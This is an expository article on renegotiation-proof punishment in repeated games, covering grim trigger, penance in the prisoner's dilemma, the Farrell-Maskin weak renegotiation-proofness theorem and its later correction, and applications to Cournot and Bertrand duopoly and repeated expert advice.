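# Renegotiation-proof punishment and precommitment for deterring defection in groups of AI agents

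## Threats, repeated games and the temptation to forgive

In game theory, a threat of punishment is a plan to hurt another player if that player breaks an agreement. It deters only if the other player expects the threatener to carry it out, and carrying it out usually hurts the threatener too. A firm that starts a price war, for example, loses revenue along with its rival. After the offence, punisher and offender may both do better by dropping the punishment, and an offender who foresees this has little to fear. Game theorists call a punishment renegotiation-proof if the parties have no shared reason to cancel it when it falls due. The other remedy is precommitment, in which a player gives up the ability to cancel the punishment, or arranges in advance to be penalized for cancelling it. The central papers on renegotiation date from the late 1980s, and their argument applies to any players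 who weigh payoffs over time, whether people, firms, states or computer programs.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and again

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect, and no court or contract binds them. In the version that Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, use, the payoffs are as follows, with player 1's payoff first in each cell:

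| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does (3 rather than 2 if the other cooperates, 0 rather than −1 if the other defects). So both defect and get 0, although both could have had 2 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. It is also Pareto-dominated, meaning that another outcome, mutual cooperation, is better for both players.

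Repetition can change this, because players can make their later actions depend on earlier ones. The game that the players repeat is called the stage game, and a strategy for the repeated game is a rule that picks an action after every possible history of play. Thomas Schelling observed in 1956 that many agreements hold only because cheating would destroy future opportunities worth more than "the momentary gain from cheating in the present instance" (quoted in Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory*, 2005).

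Players cannot sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma if they know which period is the last. In that period they have no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Nothing they do in the period before can change that, so both defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, call this the classic example of how much a fixed horizon can shrink the set of equilibria. Cooperation therefore needs either a relationship without a known end or a stage game with more than one equilibrium, a case discussed below.

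The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a player puts on the next period's payoff relative to this period's. A payoff two periods away counts δ² as much as one today. A low δ can stand for impatience, long gaps between meetings, or a high chance that the relationship ends before the next one. Mutual cooperation forever is then worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which adds up to 2/(1 − δ). Multiplying such totals by (1 − δ) turns them into averages per period, so cooperation forever averages 2.

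What a player expects from a given point in the game onward is the continuation payoff. In average terms the value of any plan splits into two parts:

value of the plan = (1 − δ) × payoff this period + δ × continuation payoff from the next period.

Almost every calculation about threats in repeated games uses this one line. A threat works by lowering the continuation payoff of someone who defects.

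The simplest such threat is grim trigger. Both players cooperate until one defects, and from then on both always defect. A player who sticks to the agreement averages 2. A player who defects gets 3 once and 0 in every later period, an average of 3(1 − δ). Sticking to the agreement is at least as good when 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ), that is, when δ is at least 1/3. At δ = 0.9, cooperating averages 2 and defecting averages 0.3.

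Milder threats also deter defection if the players are patient enough. Suppose a defection is followed by one period of mutual defection, after which both players cooperate again. The defector gains 1 today and loses 2 tomorrow, so the threat deters defection only if δ is at least 1/2. With two periods of mutual defection, the threshold falls to about 0.37, and with longer punishments it approaches 1/3, the threshold for grim trigger.

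Threats can sustain many outcomes besides cooperation. The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists believed it in the 1950s before Robert Aumann stated and proved a precise version in 1959. It says that sufficiently patient players can sustain, as an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, any average payoffs that the stage game can generate, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others can hold them to. In the prisoner's dilemma above, that floor is 0, since a player who always defects never gets less. The theorem therefore covers fair cooperation at 2 each, but also unequal deals. If two patient players alternate between mutual cooperation and a period in which only player 1 defects, they average roughly 2.5 and 0.5, and the threat of permanent defection can keep player 2 in that arrangement too.

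### Backing down alone

Nash equilibrium by itself is too lenient a test of threats. It requires only that each player's strategy be a best reply to the other's, and since a threat that works is never carried out, the test doesn't check whether carrying it out would be worthwhile. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, illustrates the problem with a market that has one incumbent firm. A second firm decides whether to enter, which costs 10. If it enters, the incumbent either shares the market or starts a price war. If they share, they split 100 evenly, so the entrant gets 40 after the entry cost and the incumbent gets 50. In a price war the market yields nothing, so the entrant loses 10 and the incumbent gets 0. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 300.

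It is a Nash equilibrium for the entrant to stay out because the incumbent would fight. The entrant prefers 0 to −10, and the incumbent loses nothing by making a threat it never has to carry out. But if the entrant comes in anyway, the incumbent gets 50 by sharing and 0 by fighting, so it shares. An entrant who looks one step ahead therefore enters. Adding a stage in which the incumbent announces that it will fight makes no difference, as Rasmusen notes, because the entrant would ignore the announcement. Precommitment would make a difference because it would bind the incumbent to fight.

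In 1965, Reinhard Selten addressed this problem with a stricter definition of equilibrium. A subgame is what remains of a game from some point onward. Strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium when no single player gains by deviating after any history, including histories that the players never expect to reach. The threat to fight fails this test because, after entry, the incumbent gains 50 by not fighting.

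In repeated games, punishing an offender may leave the punisher worse off, so the punisher needs a reason to go through with it. The usual reason is that failing to punish would itself be punished. That further punishment needs the same support, and so on. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that with discounting, punishments in such a sequence may have to become more severe at each step, which can be impossible. They nevertheless proved that the folk theorem holds for subgame-perfect equilibria when the discount factor δ is close enough to 1. With two players this is always true, and with more players it is true under a technical condition that allows the group to reward those who punished.

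Grim trigger's threat is credible by the standard of subgame perfection, without any of this machinery. After a defection, each player expects the other to defect forever. A player who cooperated anyway would get −1 instead of 0 and wouldn't change later play, so neither gains by being the only one to stop defecting. James Friedman's partial folk theorem of 1971 uses this kind of threat, a permanent return to an equilibrium of the stage game.

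### Backing down together

If the players can talk after a defection, one of them can propose that they forget it and start again. Both know they would gain by accepting, because grim trigger gives them 0 each forever, while mutual cooperation would give them 2 each. The victim has already suffered the −1, and further defection won't recover it.

Subgame perfection does not guard against this proposal, because it considers only what one player could gain by deviating while the other's strategy stays fixed. In the entry game, the incumbent can drop its threat on its own, but a player stuck in mutual defection under grim trigger needs the other player to change course at the same time. Renegotiation is such a joint decision, made after play has begun, to replace the agreed continuation with another.

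If both players foresee the pardon, the threat no longer deters defection. A defector who expects forgiveness from the next period on gets 3 once and 2 thereafter, an average of 3(1 − δ) + 2δ, or 3 − δ. That exceeds the 2 from cooperating for every δ below 1, so making the players more patient does not help. At δ = 0.9 a forgiven defection averages 2.1, which is only slightly more than 2 but enough to make defecting the better choice. The same reasoning applies again next period and to the other player.

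Shorter punishments reduce the temptation to forgive but don't remove it. If the punishment is a single period of mutual defection and δ = 0.9, each player's average continuation payoff when it begins is 1.8. Skipping it would give each of them 2. The loss is a tenth of the loss under grim trigger, but both players would still prefer to skip the punishment. The same is true of any punishment that consists of mutual defection, however brief.

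Farrell and Maskin base the objection on consistency. When the players made their agreement, they believed the threat made mutual cooperation sustainable. If they still believe that, they have no reason to give up cooperation just because one of them cheated once, even if they had agreed beforehand that they would. In Farrell and Maskin's model, the players also know each other's payoffs from the start, so the victim of a defection learns nothing about the offender that would make a fresh agreement less attractive than the original one.

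### Ray's two-period game

The problem does not depend on infinite repetition. Debraj Ray (2006), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, gives an example that needs only two periods. Each player has three actions, A, B and C:

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: B | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: C | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

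The cooperative outcome, (A, A), gives each player 4, but it is not an equilibrium of the stage game because a player who switches to B gets 5. Both (B, B), which gives each player 3, and (C, C), which gives each player 1, are equilibria, since a player who deviates alone from either gets 0. The players can therefore threaten to play the bad equilibrium instead of the good one in the last period, a threat that is unavailable in the prisoner's dilemma because it has only one equilibrium.

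The players agree to play (A, A) in the first period. If both comply, they play (B, B) in the second; if anyone deviates, they play (C, C). With discount factor δ, a player gets 4 + 3δ by complying and 5 + δ by deviating, which is one more in the first period but two less in the second. Complying is therefore at least as good when 2δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/2. The plan is then subgame perfect, because (B, B) and (C, C) are both equilibria of the stage game. Ray adds that no other equilibrium of the two-period game gives higher payoffs.

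Suppose one player deviates in the first period, and the two can talk again before the second. The plan now has them play (C, C), for 1 each, but (B, B) is also an equilibrium and gives them 3 each. Ray thinks it is "probably" unreasonable to expect them to still play (C, C). If they switch to (B, B), they will play it in the second period whatever happened in the first. Deviating from (A, A) then yields 5 + 3δ and complying yields 4 + 3δ, so each player deviates. The most they can sustain is (B, B) twice, worth 3 + 3δ to each player, which is 1 less than each could get if they couldn't talk again.

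The central paradox of the subject is that players who can always agree to cooperate from now on have no bad future to threaten each other with, and without that threat they cannot cooperate now.

The timing of the talk matters a good deal. Ray allows that the plan with (C, C) in it may be a sensible one to settle on if the players can confer only before the game begins. Rasmusen reaches the same view through a different game, in which renegotiation hurts both players even though neither has defected. Smith either takes an exit worth 10 to each player or passes the move to Jones. Jones can then take an exit worth 20 to each or start a coordination game with two equilibria, one worth 1 to each player and the other worth 2 to Smith and 30 to Jones. (Jones can also start a prisoner's dilemma worth nothing to either, but never does.) If both expect the equilibrium worth 1 each, Jones prefers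 the exit at 20, and Smith, knowing this, passes the move. But if they can confer again once the coordination game has begun, they will move to the equilibrium both prefer, so Jones would start that game to get 30. Smith foresees a payoff of only 2 and takes the first exit, which leaves each player with 10 instead of 20. Rasmusen guesses that student players in an experiment would reach the better result if they could talk only beforehand, and thinks the worse one more plausible if they could talk throughout.

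The argument assumes that players choose equilibria together. As Ray says, individual rationality implies only that they will be at some equilibrium, and (C, C) is as much an equilibrium as (B, B). But rejecting the assumption would also undermine the use of repeated games to explain cooperation, which already assumes that players steer towards the good equilibria at the start. Farrell and Maskin ask why the same players should lose that ability once play is under way, and it is hard to see a principled answer unless something stops them from talking.

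When players can talk, a theory of repeated games must specify how much past play may affect what they do next. Farrell and Maskin observe that if it had no effect, there would be no threats, and so no cooperation that rests on repetition. Nash equilibrium allows too much, because past play can commit a player to actions that hurt that same player. Subgame perfection rules this out, but past play can still lead both players into a continuation that both would gladly exchange for another. Farrell and Maskin take a position in between, in which players may choose a continuation based on past play, as long as none of the possible continuations is better for both players than another. This is the core of what they call weak renegotiation-proofness. It implies that if a punishment leaves the offender worse off than forgiveness would, it must leave the punisher at least as well off as forgiveness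 would. For example, the offender might cooperate for a while as the punisher defects.

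## Weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium: definition, theorem and examples

An agreement for a repeated game specifies the play that the parties expect and what they do after each possible breach, including breaches of a punishment. Each of these continuations has its own pair of payoffs. Farrell and Maskin call a subgame-perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof (WRP) if none of its continuations Pareto-dominates another. Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray independently arrived at the same definition, in work also published in 1989, and call it internal consistency.

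One continuation dominates another only if it makes both players strictly better off. The definition therefore counts a punishment as safe from renegotiation even if a pardon would help the offender and leave the punisher equally well off.

Grim trigger is not WRP, because both players prefer its cooperative continuation to its punishment. A plan to defect in every period whatever happens is WRP, because its only continuation is worth 0 to each player and there is no better one in the plan to switch to. Repeating any equilibrium of the stage game regardless of history is also WRP, and Farrell and Maskin use this to show that every repeated game has at least one WRP equilibrium. So a WRP agreement can still be a poor one, and the players might want to replace it with a different agreement. The definition of strongly renegotiation-proof (SRP) equilibrium addresses that possibility.

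The definition would be of little use if only such bleak plans met it, but in the prisoner's dilemma a plan with a simple punishment also does. This refutes Farrell's conjecture, in notes from 1983, that only permanent defection would survive renegotiation in that game.

### Penance in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose that player 1 defects in the standard prisoner's dilemma, where each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. Player 1 then does penance by cooperating for one period while player 2 defects, after which both go back to cooperating. If player 1 defects when the penance is due, the penance starts again in the next period. If player 2 fails to defect during player 1's penance, player 2 must do penance instead.

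Player 1, the offender, gets −1 for one period and 2 in every later period, an average of −(1 − δ) + 2δ, or 3δ − 1. Player 2 gets 3 once and 2 thereafter, an average of 3 − δ. At δ = 1/2, the offender averages 0.5 and the punisher 2.5. A pardon would give both players 2, so the offender would gain 1.5 and the punisher would lose 0.5. The plan's only continuations give the players (2, 2), (0.5, 2.5) or, when player 2 does penance, (2.5, 0.5). None of these dominates another, so the plan passes the WRP test as long as it is subgame perfect.

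For that, nobody may gain from a deviation at any point. With discounting it is enough to check deviations that last one period.

- *Defecting in the first place.* A player who defects gets 3 instead of 2 today and −1 instead of 2 tomorrow. The gain is 1 and the loss, a period later, is 3, so defection does not pay if 3δ ≥ 1.
- *Refusing the penance.* An offender who defects when the penance is due gets 0 instead of −1 today. But that only postpones the penance, so tomorrow brings −1 instead of 2. Again the gain is 1 and the loss is 3, and again δ must be at least 1/3.

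The punisher has no such temptation, since defecting against a cooperator is already the best available choice for the period.

In average payoffs, both constraints reduce to (3δ − 1)(1 − δ) ≥ 0. The threshold of 1/3 is the same as under grim trigger, so in this game the players lose nothing by using a punishment they will not want to cancel. It is also lower than the 1/2 required with a single period of mutual defection, because a penance lowers the offender's payoff by 3 and a period of mutual defection lowers it by only 2. The difference goes to the punisher.

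Longer penances are possible as long as the offender averages at least 0, which an offender can always get by defecting forever. At δ = 1/2, a two-period penance would give the offender an average of −0.25, so the offender would refuse. At δ = 0.9, the offender would accept up to ten periods. But a long penance can overcompensate the victim, who loses 3 in the period of the defection (−1 instead of 2) and recovers 1 in each period of penance. At δ = 0.9, four periods are enough to leave the victim better off than if nobody had defected. That does no harm in a model where everyone observes every action correctly, but it would give players an incentive to be wronged, or to claim that they had been.

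This result is due to van Damme (1986), whose *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* showed that if the players are patient enough, an equilibrium in which the punisher always profits from punishing can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the floor. The reviewer of the 1989 journal version called Farrell's conjecture "spectacularly wrong". Farrell and Maskin (1989), replying briefly to van Damme in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, concede that the early notes were mistaken and add that cooperation is renegotiation-proof for exactly the discount factors for which it is subgame perfect.

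### Which agreements survive

The prisoner's dilemma is a lenient case. To find out which agreements survive in other games, Farrell and Maskin use the cheating payoff, the most a player can get in one period by best-responding to what the others are meant to do. During a penance in the prisoner's dilemma, the offender's prescribed payoff is −1 but the cheating payoff is 0, because the offender could defect too. The cheating payoff matters more because an offender can refuse any punishment and take that payoff instead.

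Their Theorem 1 concerns an agreement that pays players 1 and 2 average payoffs of v₁ and v₂, both feasible and both above the lowest payoff to which the other player can hold them. If the players are patient enough, these payoffs are WRP provided that the stage game contains two suitable pairs of actions:

- a pair for punishing player 1, in which player 1's cheating payoff is less than v₁ and player 2 gets at least v₂;
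- a pair for punishing player 2, in which player 2's cheating payoff is less than v₂ and player 1 gets at least v₁.

The same actions must therefore hold the offender to a low payoff, even if the offender resists, and give the punisher at least as much as the agreement does. In the prisoner's dilemma, the penance pair meets both conditions. The offender's cheating payoff is 0, the lowest possible. The punisher gets 3, while an agreement that leaves the other player more than 0 can give at most about 2.67. So the same two penances support every agreement that the folk theorem allows, including lopsided ones such as about 2.5 for player 1 and about 0.5 for player 2. Player 2 can't improve that split by renegotiating, because player 1 would never agree to a change.

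The conditions can be shown to be sufficient by adding rules for breaches to the agreement. If player 1 deviates, the players use the pair for punishing player 1 for a fixed number of periods and then return to the agreement. If player 1 deviates during the punishment, it starts again. If player 2 stops punishing, player 1's punishment ends and player 2's begins. The same rules apply with the roles reversed when player 2 deviates, and if both deviate at once, player 2 is punished.

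To deter an offence, Farrell and Maskin make the punishment long enough that the offender's total payoff over the offence and the punishment is lower than what the agreement would have given over the same periods, even if the offence brought the highest payoff in the game. For mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the offender gets 3 from the offence and −t from t periods of punishment, compared with 2(t + 1) under the agreement, so t = 1 is enough. The punishment must also be mild enough that the offender would not prefer to take the cheating payoff forever. When δ is close to 1, a fixed number of bad periods has little effect on the average payoff, so some punishment always meets both conditions.

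Under these rules, an offender who refuses punishment gets at most the cheating payoff today and faces the whole punishment again tomorrow. Accepting is better, because the punishment, including the return to the agreement, is worth more than the cheating payoff. A patient player will not commit the first offence either, because one good period does not make up for the lower continuation payoff. The punisher gets at least the agreed payoff in every period of the punishment and would become the next offender by stopping. The players would not agree on a pardon, because the offender would gain from it but the punisher does at least as well during the punishment as under the agreement. They also would not agree to swap one player's punishment for the other's, because each prefers that the other be punished.

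The conditions are also nearly necessary. Such pairs of actions must exist in any WRP equilibrium, however patient the players are, except that the cheating payoff may equal the agreed payoff rather than be lower. The argument for this uses the continuation that is worst for player 1, with ties broken in player 2's favor. If player 1 cheats in its first period, the worst that can follow is the same continuation. He will therefore cheat unless the cheating payoff is at most his payoff from that continuation, which is itself at most v₁. Player 2 must get at least v₂ from the continuation, or both players would prefer the original agreement.

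It remains to show that player 2, the punisher, gets that much in the first period. Suppose instead that the punisher took a loss at the start and was compensated later. When the punishment was due to begin, both players would agree to skip to the later stage. The punisher would avoid the loss, and the offender would be no worse off, because by construction no continuation is worse for the offender than the present one. Each offender's worst punishment must therefore give the punisher that payoff from the first period, which is much more demanding than requiring punishment to be worthwhile in the long run.

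### A gap in the proof

Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, pointed out a mistake in the proof that these conditions suffice. It concerns agreements whose average payoffs no single pair of actions delivers, so the players have to switch between several pairs over time. Their continuation payoffs, meaning their payoffs from a given date onward, then change from period to period even if everyone complies. The agreement fails the WRP test if both players prefer the continuation payoffs at one date to those at another. Farrell and Maskin avoid this by keeping all the continuation payoffs on one downward-sloping line, which runs from the payoffs of a punishment pair through the agreed payoffs and beyond. They assumed that the players can always reach some point on the line beyond the agreed payoffs by randomizing independently.

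Günther's counterexample is a small game:

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: up | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1: down | 4, 0 | 0, 0 |

The players agree to average payoffs of 2.5 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. If they could condition their actions on a coin that both see, they could avoid the two cells with zero payoffs. When they randomize separately, they sometimes land in those cells, so player 1 can average at most about 1.34 when player 2 averages 1. Günther picks two punishment pairs that satisfy the conditions of the theorem and shows that neither line contains a reachable point beyond the agreed payoffs. A different punishment pair would make the construction work in this game, so the example shows that a step of the proof is invalid, not that the theorem is false.

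The 2017 working paper offered a new proof under the original conditions, but the published version, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon's *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (2019), proves the result under "slightly more demanding" ones. Under these conditions, as Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026) explain in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, at least one of the two punishers must do strictly better while punishing than under the agreement. The repaired theorem therefore leaves out the case in which both punishers exactly break even. Penance in the prisoner's dilemma is far from that case, and the necessity half of the theorem, on which the negative results below rest, was never in doubt.

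### What renegotiation costs in other games

In a simple Cournot duopoly, two firms sell the same good and each chooses how much to produce. They have no production costs, and the price equals 2 minus their total output. Their combined profit is highest, at 1 per period, when total output is 1. If they met only once, each would produce 2/3 and earn 4/9. Without renegotiation, patient firms could sustain any division of the collusive profit of 1 as long as each got something.

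To punish firm 1 for overproducing, the firms can have it produce nothing while firm 2 produces a quantity q. Firm 2 then earns q(2 − q), and the most firm 1 can earn by cheating is (2 − q)²/4. Raising q reduces what firm 1 can earn by cheating, but once q passes 1 it also reduces firm 2's profit. At q = 2, the harshest punishment, the price is zero and firm 2 earns nothing.

This tension causes no problem with an equal split. At q = 1, firm 2 takes the entire collusive profit, while firm 1 can get only 1/4 by cheating, well below the 1/2 it earns under the agreement. Unequal splits can be a problem because a firm with a small share has little to lose. If firm 1's share is v₁, reducing its cheating payoff to that level takes q = 2 − 2√v₁, at which firm 2 earns 4√v₁ − 4v₁. Firm 2 will carry out this punishment only if it earns at least its agreed share, 1 − v₁, which requires v₁ ≥ 1/9. Farrell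 and Maskin show that a share of exactly 1/9 also fails, so each firm must get more than 1/9 of the collusive profit. A cartel that offered firm 1 a tenth would fail, because any punishment harsh enough to deter firm 1 from cheating would leave firm 2 with less profit than forgiving it would.

The example also shows that the punishment has to be tailored to the agreement. In the standard theory, the threat of holding the offender to the lowest possible payoff works for every agreement. Here that threat is useless because carrying it out would ruin the punisher, and the quantity firm 2 should produce to punish firm 1 depends on how much firm 1 was getting under the agreement.

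In a Bertrand duopoly the same two firms set prices, and all the customers go to the cheaper one, which makes punishment harder. If the punisher earns a profit at some fixed price, the offender could charge slightly less and take almost all of that profit, so the offender's payoff from cheating is at least as high as the punisher's reward. To deter firm 1, the theorem then requires firm 1's agreed payoff to exceed firm 2's, and to deter firm 2 it requires the reverse. These conditions can't both hold, so with fixed prices the firms can sustain only the competitive outcome, in which neither makes a profit.

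The punisher can solve this problem by choosing its price at random, so that the offender does not know what price to undercut. The offender meanwhile charges too much to sell anything. Farrell and Maskin work out the best such lottery. For any cap π on the offender's expected profit from undercutting, the punisher can randomize so that any price the offender tries within the punisher's range brings an expected profit of exactly π. The punisher then earns π(1 − ln π), where ln is the natural logarithm. If the agreement gives firm 1 a share of 0.3, the cap can be no higher than 0.3, and the punisher earns at most about 0.66, less than the 0.7 it gets under the agreement. With a share of 0.4, the punisher can earn about 0.77, more than its agreed 0.6. Each firm must therefore get at least roughly 0.318 of the collusive profit, or almost a third.

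Farrell and Maskin assume that players can observe each other's randomizations afterwards, so nobody has to verify a lottery from a single price. They add that this assumption is not strictly necessary.

An agreement can fail because punishing a breach earns the punisher too little. In an advertising game that Farrell and Maskin devise, the firms jointly earn 3 if one advertises heavily and the other lightly, all of which goes to the heavy advertiser. A firm can also run "dirty" advertising that turns a rival's heavy campaign against it, which earns the dirty advertiser 2 and costs the rival 2. This punishment is effective because an offender who must advertise heavily against a dirty campaign can get no more than 0 by cheating. But no effective punishment earns the punisher more than 2. An agreement that promised one firm 2.5 of the joint 3 would therefore collapse at its first breach, because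 that firm would rather pardon the offender than punish it. Efficient agreements survive only if each firm gets between 1 and 2.

The most extreme of their examples is a version of stone-scissors-paper in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and a tie is worth 0 to both:

| | Player 2: stone | Player 2: scissors | Player 2: paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: paper | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: stone | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
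| Player 1: scissors | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium of a single game, both players choose each action a third of the time and get 1/3 on average. They could do better by taking turns to win, which avoids ties. Patient players would then average about 1/2 each, and they could sustain this if they couldn't renegotiate.

With renegotiation, the players cannot improve on 1/3. Suppose that player 2, while punishing player 1, plays its most likely action with probability m. Player 1 can cheat by playing whatever beats that action, and so wins with probability m. Player 2 wins with probability at most m, because each of player 1's actions loses to only one of player 2's. The offender's cheating payoff is therefore at least as high as the punisher's reward. The same was true with fixed prices in the Bertrand game, but here randomizing does not help. By the theorem, player 1's agreed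 payoff can be no lower than player 2's, and by the same argument with the roles reversed it can be no higher. Every continuation must therefore give the two players equal payoffs. All continuations must also have the same payoffs, because otherwise one would give both players more than another and dominate it. Deviating then cannot change a player's future payoff, so each period's play has to be an equilibrium of the single game.

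In all of these games, the outcome depends on how far the punisher's reward can be separated from what the offender could gain by resisting. The two can be separated completely in the prisoner's dilemma but not at all in stone-scissors-paper.

### How typical the bad case is

The stone-scissors-paper example depends on an exact balance of payoffs. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, observe that slight changes to the payoffs restore an efficient WRP equilibrium for discount factors near 1. They prove that in a generic two-player game with finitely many actions, sufficiently patient players have a WRP equilibrium whose average payoffs are Pareto-efficient. "Generic" here means that the games with this property form an open and dense set. Any game with the property keeps it under small enough changes, and every game without it is arbitrarily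 close to games that have it.

In the core of their proof, Evans and Maskin search along the efficient frontier, the set of payoff pairs that cannot be improved for both players. At each end of the frontier, the terms may have to move in favour of the player for whom that end is worst before both players can be punished. The required adjustment changes continuously along the frontier, so there must be a point where none is needed. They then show that in a generic game this point, or one near it, meets the conditions of Theorem 1, unless the stage game already has an efficient equilibrium, which the players can simply repeat.

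This result guarantees that some efficient agreement is WRP, but it may not be the one the players wanted. In a Cournot duopoly, many efficient agreements are WRP, but the one that gives firm 1 a tenth of the profit is not. A punishment can also be inefficient and still be WRP, as long as the punisher gets a high enough payoff from it. The guarantee holds only if the players are patient enough, and how patient they must be depends on the game.

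### Advice from an expert

Kivinen and Kuzmics apply the theory to a repeated relationship between an expert and a decision-maker. In each period the expert learns the state of the world and sends a message, and the decision-maker, who knows nothing else about the state, chooses an action. Economists call this cheap talk, because the messages don't directly affect payoffs and bind nobody. The two sides want somewhat different things, so the expert has a reason to misreport the state. Kivinen and Kuzmics have in mind a long-serving official who advises an elected politician and whom the politician cannot replace.

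If the two meet only once, the expert typically reveals at most part of the truth. If they meet repeatedly and the truth comes out after each decision, the decision-maker can threaten never to listen again after a single lie. This threat is enough to make a patient expert completely honest, and the decision-maker then makes full use of the information. The threat is subgame perfect because the decision-maker gains nothing by listening to meaningless messages, and the expert gains nothing by sending informative ones that will be ignored. But it has the same flaw as grim trigger, since both sides would want to restore communication.

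In the prisoner's dilemma, penance removes the flaw with no loss of payoff. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that nothing removes it completely here. If the decision-maker has a single best action in each state, that action differs from state to state, and the expert sometimes prefers another of those actions, then every WRP equilibrium gives the decision-maker less than the best possible payoff by at least a fixed amount. This amount depends on the game, but it stays above zero however patient the players are.

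The reason is that, by Theorem 1, a punishment of the expert must give the decision-maker at least as high a payoff as the agreement does. If the agreement already gives the decision-maker almost the best possible payoff, the punishment can match it only if the expert keeps telling the truth and the decision-maker keeps acting on it in nearly the same way. The expert would then gain about as much by lying during the punishment as by lying under the agreement, so the punishment does not deter lying. The prisoner's dilemma is different because the punisher can be rewarded with a payoff of 3, which is more than it gets from mutual cooperation.

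A compromise can survive renegotiation. In the efficient WRP equilibria that Kivinen and Kuzmics construct, the expert is truthful and the decision-maker does not fully exploit this, choosing an action in each state that gives some weight to the expert's wishes. In their simplest case, with two states and two actions, the decision-maker sometimes takes the action the expert prefers and sometimes the one that is best for itself given the information. After a lie, the expert must remain truthful while the decision-maker mixes between its own best action given the information and the worst action for the expert. The decision-maker can bear the loss from sometimes choosing the worst action for the expert because it no longer makes concessions to the expert.

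Under subgame perfection, the highest payoff a patient decision-maker can secure does not depend on the expert's bias or the probabilities of the states. Both matter when the players can renegotiate. In a standard model where the expert always wants a somewhat higher action than the decision-maker, a more biased expert leaves the decision-maker worse off, but even with an extremely biased expert the decision-maker does better than by ignoring the advice. In a model where the expert wants the highest possible action in every state, more uncertainty about the state hurts the decision-maker and benefits the expert, whose information is then worth more.

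The gap in the 1989 proof does not affect these results. Farrell and Maskin's argument failed where independent randomization could not produce the agreed payoffs, but in cheap-talk games a single pair of strategies can produce any feasible average payoff. The basic model assumes that each side sees the other's complete strategy after every round, including what the expert would have said in states that did not occur. Kivinen and Kuzmics call this assumption extremely strong, and show that their main result still holds when the two sides observe only the actual state, message and action.

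## Stronger definitions and what each rules out

For two patient players in the prisoner's dilemma, permanent defection and the penance agreement are both WRP equilibria, though permanent defection gives each player 0 and the penance agreement gives each 2. Weak renegotiation-proofness allows the players to stay in permanent defection because it compares an agreement only with its own continuations. Farrell and Maskin therefore treat it as necessary but not sufficient for a credible agreement.

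The same doubt applies to punishments. When it is time to punish, the players' agreement may offer no other continuation that both prefer, yet both may still prefer a different agreement. Whether they would switch depends on whether they could trust the new agreement, which needs its own punishments. The stronger definitions differ mainly in which other agreements they allow the players to switch to.

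### Any other WRP agreement

The strictest definition lets players switch to any feasible outcome. An agreement between two players then survives only if every continuation, including punishments, is Pareto-efficient, a property Ariel Rubinstein called strong perfection in 1980. Penance in the standard prisoner's dilemma meets this requirement. At δ = 0.9, the offender's average payoff from the start of the penance is 1.7 and the punisher's is 2.1, and any outcome that gives the punisher more leaves the offender with less. Farrell and Maskin think the requirement is too strict in general, because players have no reason to abandon an agreement for one they could not keep.

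A stronger definition lets the players switch to any other weakly renegotiation-proof (WRP) equilibrium. A WRP equilibrium is strongly renegotiation-proof (SRP) if none of its continuations is worse for both players than another WRP equilibrium. This rules out permanent defection in the prisoner's dilemma when the players are patient. The payoffs that remain as the discount factor δ approaches 1 are the efficient ones that give each player more than 0.

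In the Cournot duopoly, where two firms choose quantities and can earn at most 1 between them, SRP also excludes some efficient agreements. A split of 0.2 for firm 1 and 0.8 for firm 2 is WRP if the firms are patient. To punish firm 1, firm 2 can produce 1.2 while firm 1 produces nothing. Firm 2 then earns 0.96, and firm 1 could get at most 0.16 by cheating. Suppose the punishment lasts long enough to carry a tenth of the weight in the firms' average payoffs, and the firms then return to the agreement. When the punishment begins, firm 1 expects 0.18 and firm 2 expects 0.816. These add up to only 0.996 because an output of 1.2 is above the profit-maximizing output of 1. Both firms would gain by moving to a permanent split of 0.182 and 0.818, which adds up to 1 and is itself WRP.

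Farrell and Maskin show that only punishments without waste survive in this game. Firm 2 must therefore produce exactly 1 while punishing firm 1, and firm 1 could earn 1/4 by cheating. So each firm needs more than a quarter of the collusive profit, compared with more than a ninth under WRP.

The Bertrand duopoly, where the firms set prices, is worse, because the punisher has to randomize over prices below the monopoly price, so an effective punishment always wastes profit. For example, the firms might agree to an equal split and punish cheating with a lottery over prices that limits the offender's cheating payoff to 0.4 and earns the punisher about 0.77. If the punishment again carries a tenth of the weight, firm 1 expects 0.45 when its punishment begins and firm 2 expects about 0.527. Both would rather switch to an agreement that gives them 0.46 and 0.54. But if firm 2 then breaks that agreement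 and faces the same kind of punishment, firm 1 expects about 0.491 and firm 2 expects 0.486, so both would rather switch to the equal split.

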